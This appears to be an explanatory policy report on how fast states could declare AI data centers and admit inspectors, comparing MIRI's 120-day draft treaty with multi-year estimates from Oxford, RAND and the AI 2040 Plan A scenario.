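# How quickly AI data centers could be brought under international declaration and inspection

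## What declaring and inspecting AI data centers involves

Under a declaration and inspection regime for AI data centers, states would report their large AI computing sites to one another, or to an international body, and admit inspectors to check the reports. The aim would be to verify compliance with an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such an agreement might cap the computation used to train a new model, or stop the training of new models for a time. No such regime exists. The closest precedents are in nuclear and chemical arms control, where states have filed declarations and received inspectors for decades.

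The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. States report their material to the agency, and its inspectors verify the reports through visits, measurements, cameras and seals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare any stocks they hold and certain civilian chemical plants. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits declared sites and can inspect undeclared sites at short notice if a member requests it.

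### What a frontier data center contains

AI data centers run on AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip that the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Operators mount the chips in servers, commonly eight H100s in each, and stack the servers in racks, which are steel cabinets somewhat taller than a person. Cables and switches connect the racks into a cluster, a set of chips that can work together on one task.

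Most of the remaining equipment supplies power to the chips or cools them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them can draw 35 megawatts, not counting switches, pumps and other equipment. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which fans, chilled water and large outdoor cooling units carry away. Substations and cooling units are hard to hide, which helps anyone looking for undeclared sites.

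Developers use these clusters in two ways. The first is training, in which the chips process vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numerical values (the model's weights) to improve the model's predictions. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest training runs of that year at about 10^25 arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. One chip would therefore need almost 800 years for such a run, and 10,000 chips about a month, which is why frontier AI depends on large clusters. The computation used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists.

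In inference, which means running a finished model, each copy fits on a few chips or a few dozen and can answer users without exchanging anything with other copies. Training needs a very fast network because the chips constantly send each other corrections to the model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, proposes a kind of data center based on this difference. Groups of 128 chips would have fast links among themselves and only slow links to the outside, so they could still serve text to users but would be of little use in a large training run.

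Without such a restriction, an operator can switch the same building from inference to training without moving a rack. The two have also become harder to distinguish, because much recent training consists of letting a model attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, and generating those attempts is itself inference. Inspectors can therefore count chips to learn what a site is capable of, but to learn what it has been doing they need workload verification, the separate and harder job of checking what computation a chip has performed.

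Most proposals start with the hardware because chips are physical, countable and made in very few factories, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm in seconds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

### One site, from first report to challenge inspection

Suppose a company runs 50,000 H100 chips in one building, and its country has joined an agreement that covers clusters of that size.

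The company first reports to its own government. Treaties bind states, so the government needs a law or an order that compels the company to report. The report would give the data center's address, owner and power supply, the number and models of its chips, and how the network connects them. A regime could also require reports on computations. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firm renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access.

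The government then collects the reports from all its companies, adds whatever its own agencies run, and files a declaration, the state's formal report of the facilities and equipment that the agreement covers. The length of the list depends on the threshold. A high threshold keeps the list short and the inspectorate small, but Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many locations, so a state could cheat by using several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips, each too small to declare. They think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. The choice of threshold makes no difference to the imaginary site, but it could multiply the number of places that inspectors need to visit.

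The next step is the baseline inspection, a first visit to check the site against its initial declaration. Inspectors might follow the sequence that Wasil and colleagues say the OPCW uses: an initial tour, a detailed plan, the physical inspection, then a review of the site's records. In a data center, the physical inspection would involve walking the halls, counting racks, opening some servers and comparing the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory. Before leaving, the team could fit cameras and seals so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could do this much immediately, given access to the building. Wasil and colleagues also include reading activity logs from the chips, and they add that detecting forbidden training runs would probably require new rules for the hardware.

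The company will dislike being inspected because its halls may contain customers' data, an unusual network design or the weights of an unreleased model, and some of the work may be for its country's military. States therefore have to agree on access rules, which set out where inspectors may go, what they may see, measure and bring, and how they protect secrets. Arms control has a standard compromise called managed access, in which the host may cover or restrict access to sensitive items but must answer the inspectors' question in some other way. If the company covers a rack of secret networking equipment, for example, it might let the inspectors measure the rack's power draw to show that no AI chips are running underneath.

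After the baseline visit, the site receives routine inspections, which require no suspicion of a violation. Inspectors examine the seals, recount a sample and ask about changes. The parties negotiate how often they visit. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The earlier START I treaty kept monitors at some facilities continuously, an arrangement that Wasil and colleagues also consider for data centers.

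Suppose a rival government's satellites pick up new cooling units on a warehouse 30 kilometers away. The warehouse has not been declared, so inspectors will never see it on a routine visit. The rival can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, on suspicion of a violation. A host has more reason to resist this kind of visit than any other, because it cannot prepare for it and did not choose the place.

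### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what the state has declared is accurate, which for the company's building means that it holds 50,000 chips of the listed models. The warehouse matters for completeness, which is whether the state has declared everything it had to. A team can check correctness at one site by going there and counting, but no number of visits to declared sites can establish completeness, because that depends on what is in the rest of the state's territory.

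Evidence that a declaration is complete has to come from elsewhere, much of it from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote ways of monitoring another state. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include customs records, financial transactions, electricity consumption and insiders willing to talk. They also name a way to evade each method. A state could build underground, pump waste heat into a lake, or put the data center inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention.

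Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because so few firms make the chips. Manufacturers' delivery records can be compared with a country's declarations. If, for example, the records show 400,000 H100-equivalents delivered and the declarations total 370,000, someone has to account for the other 30,000, which may have been scrapped, stored, resold abroad or installed in a hidden cluster. The method is weakest for chips that were smuggled or that changed hands before anyone kept such records, because nobody can fully account for them later. So although inspectors might confirm a single declaration in days, confidence that a country has hidden nothing would take years to build.

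### Five milestones

The stand-up time of a regime is the time from the political decision to create it until it reaches a stated milestone. Five milestones cover the ground:

1. Signature: representatives of the governments sign an agreed text.
2. Legal entry into force: the text becomes binding, usually after enough parliaments have approved it.
3. First declarations: states hand over their initial lists of sites and equipment.
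4. First inspection: a team enters a declared site and checks it.
5. Routine coverage of all declared sites: every site on the lists has had its baseline inspection and is on a schedule of regular visits.

How long an agreement takes depends on which milestone is counted. Presidents Obama and Medvedev announced in April 2009 that they would negotiate New START, and they signed it a year later. It entered into force in February 2011, 22 months after the announcement. The two sides then had 45 days to exchange their first data, and inspections could start after 60 days. The treaty therefore took one year to sign and about two years to reach inspections, even though the two governments had been inspecting each other's missiles since the 1990s.

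The gaps between milestones can be much wider. States began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and thirty years later it has still not entered into force, although its preparatory commission has written procedures for on-site inspections. The order can also change, since governments may agree to file declarations or admit inspectors before a treaty legally binds them. The last two milestones differ mainly in scale. A first inspection requires one trained team and one willing host, while routine coverage requires enough teams for every site on a list that may still be growing.

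### Starting before the tools are ready

Researchers have proposed two main ways to learn what chips have been doing without exposing the operator's secrets, and neither is ready for use between rival states. One is tamper-resistant reporting, in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip would record its activity and disable the chip if anyone tried to open the casing. The other is a trusted data center, with equipment that both sides accept as secure, where a verifier would re-run samples of the declared work and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though they thought developers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for such hardware that range from two years and tens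 of millions of dollars to impossible. Governments might still want a regime sooner, because physical access can often replace the missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart stress, and every month without a count adds chips that no inspector has recorded. Some agreements also need less workload verification than others. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a forum essay by a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then allow the data centers to switch back on.

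### The political position in late 2026

Governments are discussing AI risk at the highest level, but the commitments they have announced do not include declaring or inspecting data centers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). That same week President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A day later Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the Security Council to work toward systems for governments to verify each other's commitments, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance's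 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". The most specific point was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

Britain has proposed something closer to verification. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. One of the four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, but the announcement does not mention counting chips or visiting computing sites. Outside checks are arriving first at the national level. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire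 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that American AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

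## A 120-day timetable: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The fastest detailed plan for declaring and inspecting AI data centers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give every member state 120 days to find its AI clusters, list them and bring them into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades, because they think it could well kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a level that about 30 models had exceeded more than tenfold by 2025, and would restrict research into better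 algorithms and chips.

Scher and colleagues (2026) do not think governments are ready for this. They judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop, and when they republished the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, they kept the statement that the political will does not yet exist. The 120 days are therefore a guess at how fast states could move once their leaders saw AI as a threat to everyone's survival. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses and expect others to study and revise them.

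The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. A new Coalition Technical Body would collect the declarations and coordinate inspections. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same main deadlines but put a new international agency in charge of inspecting. In the November 2025 version, member states do much of the monitoring themselves and draw on their own intelligence services. That is probably faster, because the two governments already employ people who can do some of the work, whereas a new agency would have to hire everyone.

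### A limit of 16 chips

The agreement requires states to declare any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if their servers can exchange more than 25 gigabits of data a second, or if they are networked to work together. Two servers with eight H100s each are at the limit, so adding a third in the same building creates a cluster that the state must declare. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster. The 16 chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

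Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the limit partly by calculating how long an illicit training run would take on that many chips. Running low-precision arithmetic at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a training run would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, above which it needs monitoring and approval, and two years to reach the banned 10^24. The limit also spares almost all hobbyists, since very few own that many chips.

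The chip limit may have to come down. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, holding the risk constant would mean cutting the limit to about five chips after one year and two chips after two years. The agreement restricts research largely to prevent this.

Cheaters could also link many clusters that are each too small to declare. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) previews a report on that problem, and one of the July workshop papers in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests countermeasures. If the remedy is a lower size limit for declaration, states will have more sites to list and will need more time.

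### What states must do by day 120

Under Article V, each state has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate and inventory all its covered clusters and consolidate them in facilities that it has declared to the technical body. By the same deadline it must submit a register that gives each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the connections between them. The state must update the register at least every 90 days.

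Between updates, a state must give 14 days' notice of any chip transfer, even within its own borders, and wait for the technical body to approve it. Inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. Otherwise, a state could report working chips as scrap and install them somewhere else.

Under consolidation, the chips in a large data center stay where they are, in private ownership, and the site gets cameras, seals and inspectors. The owner of a small cluster may have to send the chips to a larger monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors must be able to reach every site, and the draft suggests that each be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. States may not spread their chips across so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the technical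 body can tell them to consolidate further. Having fewer sites would reduce the number of inspectors needed but would require moving more chips first.

Member states also accept continuous checks on what the declared chips are doing. If the technical body cannot determine this, the operator must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. The timetable can be so short largely because of this fallback. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, allows a few years for verifying rules on data centers, partly because one of its schemes involves building and installing new hardware. Scher and colleagues' timetable does not depend on such hardware, but a country could lose the use of much of its computing capacity until the hardware is available.

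### Challenge inspections within 24 hours

The terms for challenge inspections in Article X of the draft look strict. Once the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the team in. Others may watch the site in the meantime, and officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

However, the council has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory. The earlier version required only a majority of a 15-member council, so the revision weakened the procedure against the two countries that matter most. A country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but the draft sets no deadline for the council's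 decision, and the 24 hours begin only after the council approves the inspection.

The inspected country and the country requesting the inspection must both approve the inspectors. It makes sense for the technical body to keep lists of approved people, but governments would then have to vet and accept each other's experts before the first emergency. The yearly maximum of 20 visits is easier to defend for large sites than for small ones. Few buildings in a country can power 10,000 chips unnoticed, so 20 visits might cover the suspicious ones, but clusters of 17 chips could be almost anywhere.

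### Large sites in days, small ones in years

Scher and colleagues consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy as well. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Ten thousand H100s draw at least 7 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites. A hundred H100s fit in a few racks in an office building, so investigators have to rely on sales records, interviews, informants and undercover purchases. Sales records are also weakest for China, where suspicion is greatest, because of smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into the country.

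The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that states could locate the large data centers in days or weeks, but that consolidating the chips could take longer. As an alternative to a single deadline, it suggests tiers: data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller clusters after that. However, it thinks this approach would give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

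An appendix to the agreement contains a fuller schedule. The table lists the schedule's dates alongside the time a cluster of each size would need for a training run of 10^24 operations, using the authors' figures for both.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Days needed to reach 10^24 operations | Date for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
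| 1,000 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

The dates closely follow the training times, except for the largest clusters, which could finish a banned run in under three hours. The draft agreement appears to set each date by how soon a cluster of that size could become dangerous. That is a reasonable way to decide what a treaty should require, but it is weak evidence of how fast officials can work.

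The appendix also conflicts with Article V, which requires states to locate and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days. The appendix gives them until the second year for clusters of 16 to 100. The two are partly compatible, because under the appendix owners should have reported all covered clusters to their governments by day 100. A state could therefore file its register on time and then spend many more months looking for owners who had not reported. Its declaration might be correct by day 120 but would be incomplete, and the state would already have missed Article V's deadline for consolidating the small clusters.

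This matters less than it might seem for how quickly inspections could begin, because a small number of very large sites hold most AI chips. On the draft agreement's schedule, most of the world's AI computing capacity would be on a register within days, even though most clusters would not. Raising the limit from 16 chips to 10,000 would avoid nearly all of the slow work, but the agreement would then miss anyone able to train a model across several smaller sites.

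### The claim that inspections could start immediately

MIRI had published an even faster-sounding claim a year earlier. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that physical inspections "could be implemented immediately", meaning the counting and camera work of a baseline inspection. Their claim is about technology, since inspectors need no new inventions to enter a data center and count servers. If a host were willing, a first visit could probably take place within weeks.

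But the conditions are demanding. Inspectors need physical access, which Scher and Thiergart acknowledge would be politically difficult to get. Their study assumes that the world's major powers would show political will comparable to that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also assumes that countries report their own data centers and keep a registry of who owns which chips and where. They rate such a registry as highly feasible and estimate that it would take less than a year. They expect the first count to be hard, because millions of AI chips are already in use and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

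MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the study uses the softer wording "almost immediately with current technology". It adds that inspections would need a tighter and more detailed agreement than remote monitoring would. Negotiating that agreement is likely to take much longer than the first visit.

### What has to happen before day 1

The 120 days begin at entry into force, so they exclude negotiation, signature and ratification. New START took 22 months from its announcement to entry into force, even though its two parties had decades of practice in inspecting each other. The United States and China have no comparable experience with data centers. The draft needs only two governments to begin, which helps. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could hold back countries outside the agreement, which some critics say would race ahead. If MIRI is right,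 the agreement would not have to wait for ratification by most of the world's countries.

Negotiators would also need to fill gaps in the draft. Scher and colleagues leave a good deal to annexes that nobody has written, including a precise definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring chip factories. Sensitive sites may get more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, but the draft does not specify what inspectors may see, measure or carry in. Scher and colleagues recognize that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, and they leave the Executive Council's members to work out the terms. Agreeing on access could easily be the slowest part of the negotiation among states that distrust each other.

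The Coalition Technical Body would also need a director, a budget, offices and staff. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties, according to the annotations to the earlier draft, but AI has no equivalent body. Under the schedule in the appendix, inspectors go to the major data centers on day 1 to stop anyone from removing chips, so governments would have to recruit, train and vet them before the agreement takes effect.

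Governments also need legal power to make companies report their chips and, in some cases, give up possession of them. For the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. They also cite the American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for regulating private industry under a treaty. Congress passed that law in 1998, a year after the convention entered into force, and a similar delay would be about three times as long as the 120-day timetable.

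Relocating chips from small clusters may also require new buildings. If a country had 1,000 companies and university departments with 100 H100s each, it would need space for 100,000 chips and 70 megawatts of power for the chips alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that states might have to build more data center capacity for relocated chips, but it does not estimate how long that would take.

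### Preparation and the staged path

Scher and colleagues answer most of these objections by arguing that states would already have begun preparing. They expect that before the agreement takes effect, governments will have been tracking domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, with most attention to those above 10,000. Intelligence agencies probably know where the large AI data centers are. Governments would use the waiting period to train staff and prepare buildings for relocated chips. AI companies that expected the agreement could install cameras and limits on network speed in advance, so inspectors would only have to check the equipment.

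With all of that in place, registering the largest sites within a few weeks seems plausible. But the objection about timing still stands, because the preparation is much of the work of setting up a regime. The total wait would be the 120 days plus months or years of preparation, and the draft agreement gives no estimate of how long that preparation would take.

MIRI presents its path to the agreement as a hypothetical scenario. It does not expect countries to leap to the full draft "from a standing start", although it argues that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. In the first stage, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, renounce first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking chips domestically and make limited declarations of what they find. In the second, they would set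 up secure channels between officials, warn each other before large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of data centers. In the third, they would negotiate binding limits and test verification methods together. The agreement, with its 120-day timetable, would take effect only in the fourth stage.

None of these stages has a set length. Under this sequence, the first declarations need not wait for a treaty, since the two governments could exchange lists of their large sites in the second stage, perhaps years before anyone had a duty to inspect them. The dialogue and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resemble parts of the first two stages, but their agreement does not include the exchange of data center locations, which would do most to shorten a later timetable.

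Going in stages also carries a risk that the authors take seriously. The longer states wait, the more chips there are to find and the fewer operations a dangerous model may need. Another of the 2026 workshop papers that MIRI summarizes discusses how states that delay could lose the option to govern AI, and proposes steps to keep it open. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That preparation could include much of the groundwork that Scher and colleagues assume will be finished before day 1.

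## Plans that allow one to several years

Other proposals for checking AI data centers allow from a year to decades. These timelines are mostly for developing equipment that shows what chips are computing, or for building international institutions step by step.

### The Oxford estimate for rules on computation

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack and 26 co-authors, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on developing and running AI in data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One of its charts compares what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of such effort, so "a few years" probably means up to five.

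In the chart, rules on data center computations go from unverifiable today to verifiable after five years. The chart's answer for a system that detects and responds to AI emergencies changes from no to maybe. Verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons improves only from "very limited" to "limited", because weapons move around and armies keep them secret.

States could already verify some other agreements with existing hardware. If several countries pooled chips and money in a joint project, members could see through the project where the resources went, much as members of the European Coal and Steel Community could in the 1950s. Countries could also share AI chips, or knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender could accept the risk of misuse. But none of these agreements limits what a country may train, and enforcing such limits is the usual reason for wanting inspectors in data centers.

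Enforcing limits on AI training requires verifying what workloads data centers run. Outsiders can do little of this remotely, so a country has to help prove its own compliance. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme for this, but it requires two things that do not yet exist.

One option is narrow-purpose verification hardware, meaning devices in the data center that only collect or check evidence about the chips' work. Both governments need to satisfy themselves that a device has no hidden functions, and a simple device is much easier to examine than an H100 chip, which has 80 billion transistors. The other option is a mutually verified data center, which would test confidential records and release only the result. An inspector might learn that a training run stayed under a limit without seeing the model or the data.

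The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, some of which add to the work required. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centers would need checking as well as large ones. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. An agreement limited to a few dozen large commercial sites could presumably start sooner. The estimate counts from the start of the "serious effort", so it can't be converted to a calendar date until someone decides that the effort has begun.

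### Six layers, some nearly ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. It considers only large-scale computing, defined as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides the inspectors' job into establishing that the declared uses of those chips follow the rules and establishing that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones.

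Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Chipmakers must adopt new designs, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
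| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers need suitable taps and a way to prove that a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Engineers need better models of power use, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked data |
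| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties find the evidence hard to check |

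In the paper's summary, Baker and colleagues rank readiness by the work that remains and give no estimates in years. They call whistleblower programs ready to implement and think the three layers based on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

For example, suppose power meters show that 10,000 H100s ran at full load for 30 days. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the chips would perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, and an operator who declared that much work would appear compliant. But if the chips really reached 45 percent, they performed another 1.3 × 10^24 undeclared operations, which is more than the 10^24 at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban a training run. To detect this, inspectors would need to know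 the efficiency of the operator's software to within a few percentage points, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

Taps and sensors could probably arrive sooner than new chips, since engineers could retrofit some versions to the chips that data centers already have. Baker and colleagues say they found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified. A plausible design can still fail when a well-funded government tries to fool it, so they ask for pilot programs and for teams that attack the equipment.

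### Plan A and its one to two years

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has a more optimistic estimate for the equipment. On 9 July 2026 it released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which decisive action by the United States and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

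The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the text, explains the verification steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI releases convinces Washington that it cannot slow down alone, so it proposes a joint regime and Beijing agrees. The two governments then do three things:

1. They take joint control of new chips. The few companies that design and make AI chips may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries watch the factories.
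2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and investigators trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centers, which the plan calls "whitesites". Each country's auditors check that the monitoring equipment in the other's whitesites is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

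Other countries join later in exchange for benefits such as access to the AI models. By the early 2030s, the United States and China are again training larger models, under a limit they raise together, so in this scenario they have at most a few years to set up the system.

For this part of the plan, Alexander reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, but gives no date by which they could do so. Alexander also reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. Installing it in every whitesite would take additional time. Alexander has recommended grants to organizations building the technology, which suggests some knowledge of the field but also an interest in its success. Both figures date from July, and the AI Futures Project was still publishing corrections and updates to the plan in late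 September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

The 98.5 percent estimate looks high for China, given the smuggling. If 100,000 smuggled H100s, the low end of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate, stayed hidden, China would need about 6.7 million H100-equivalents in total for the missing share to be only 1.5 percent. The 98.5 percent could still be right, because some smuggled chips may be in large data centers that satellites can spot. Even if it is right, 1.5 percent of a very large stock is a lot of computing power. The AI Futures Project accepts the gap because it calculates that a secret project with only those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

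That calculation depends on how fast algorithms improve. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that Plan A does nothing to slow the search for more efficient learning algorithms, which could make a modest number of chips dangerous. Another called this overstated and pointed to the plan's measures to slow algorithmic progress. The critic answered that the plan still lacks the strongest measure, penalties for spreading new discoveries among researchers. A further reply was that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. The plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, contrary to the original objection, but any chips that inspectors had missed would still matter more as algorithms improved.

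A second criticism is that getting China's agreement could delay the plan's start. The plan assumes that China would agree because it shares many American worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. A shared regime would expose sensitive research and constrain the military, and the Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as part of its own security. If Friedman is right, engineers could finish the equipment on time and then wait years for permission to install it in China.

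### How far the equipment had come by late 2026

The equipment was not ready in December 2026, but people working on it have begun to agree on what to build. David (in Somerville), who published an essay on the subject on December 1 of that year, thinks getting it closer to ready would make a treaty cheaper and more likely.

About 40 researchers and representatives of companies, think tanks and nonprofits met for several days to draw up roadmaps at a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, they mostly agreed on a minimum viable product, the simplest version that would be useful. The operator would declare its work, and the other side would check it with devices retrofitted to the data center and a small verification cluster that can send very little information out. Cankaya lists among the participants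 Gabriel Kulp, who co-wrote the six-layer study, and Romeo Dean, who led the verification research for Plan A.

The 2026 working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design of this kind in more detail. Network taps capture evidence of the work as it happens, and each piece can be traced to particular hardware and a particular time. The system then makes any later change to the records detectable, for example by storing a short digital fingerprint of each one. Inspectors choose some records at random and repeat the computation on separate machines with no outside connection. If the results differ from the records, the operator has to explain the difference.

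Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of records. If an operator has falsified 1 percent of its records and inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, whether the operator has thousands of records or billions. To recognize a false record, inspectors must be able to repeat the computation and reliably compare the results. AI chips can produce slightly different results when they run the same model twice, so engineers have to control those differences or set a tolerance that a cheater cannot exploit.

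The design avoids one long delay because it does not require a chip that both governments trust. The fast machines that repeat the computations can be ordinary hardware. Only a few very simple devices, which compare results and control what information leaves, need the highest level of trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could serve as a fallback once they mature.

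However, the paper still calls its choice between these methods tentative. The *System overview* also links to a report on a first test of memory wipes, which would clear a machine's memory so that an operator could not hide data or programs there. The test was by Amodo, whose co-founder Thomas Milton discussed verification technology on the podcast *80,000 Hours* in October 2026. First tests and tentative choices are roughly what one would expect a year or two before a working product, if nothing goes badly wrong, but they are far from equipment that has withstood attacks by a hostile intelligence agency.

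Installation would add time, though perhaps less than development. A site with 50,000 H100s has 6,250 servers of eight chips each. Suppose each server needs one device and a crew can fit and test 50 devices a day. Ten crews would finish the site in about 13 working days. At the same rate, 100 crews would need 250 working days, or about a year, to equip ten million chips. These rates are illustrative, and the estimates exclude the time needed to manufacture the devices and for both governments to examine them.

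### Inspections as the last step

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from existing institutions instead of equipment. It proposes domestic regulation of frontier AI, an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA, an agreement to control advanced chips, and a joint AI project between the United States and its allies. Belfield thinks building these institutions could take "years or decades".

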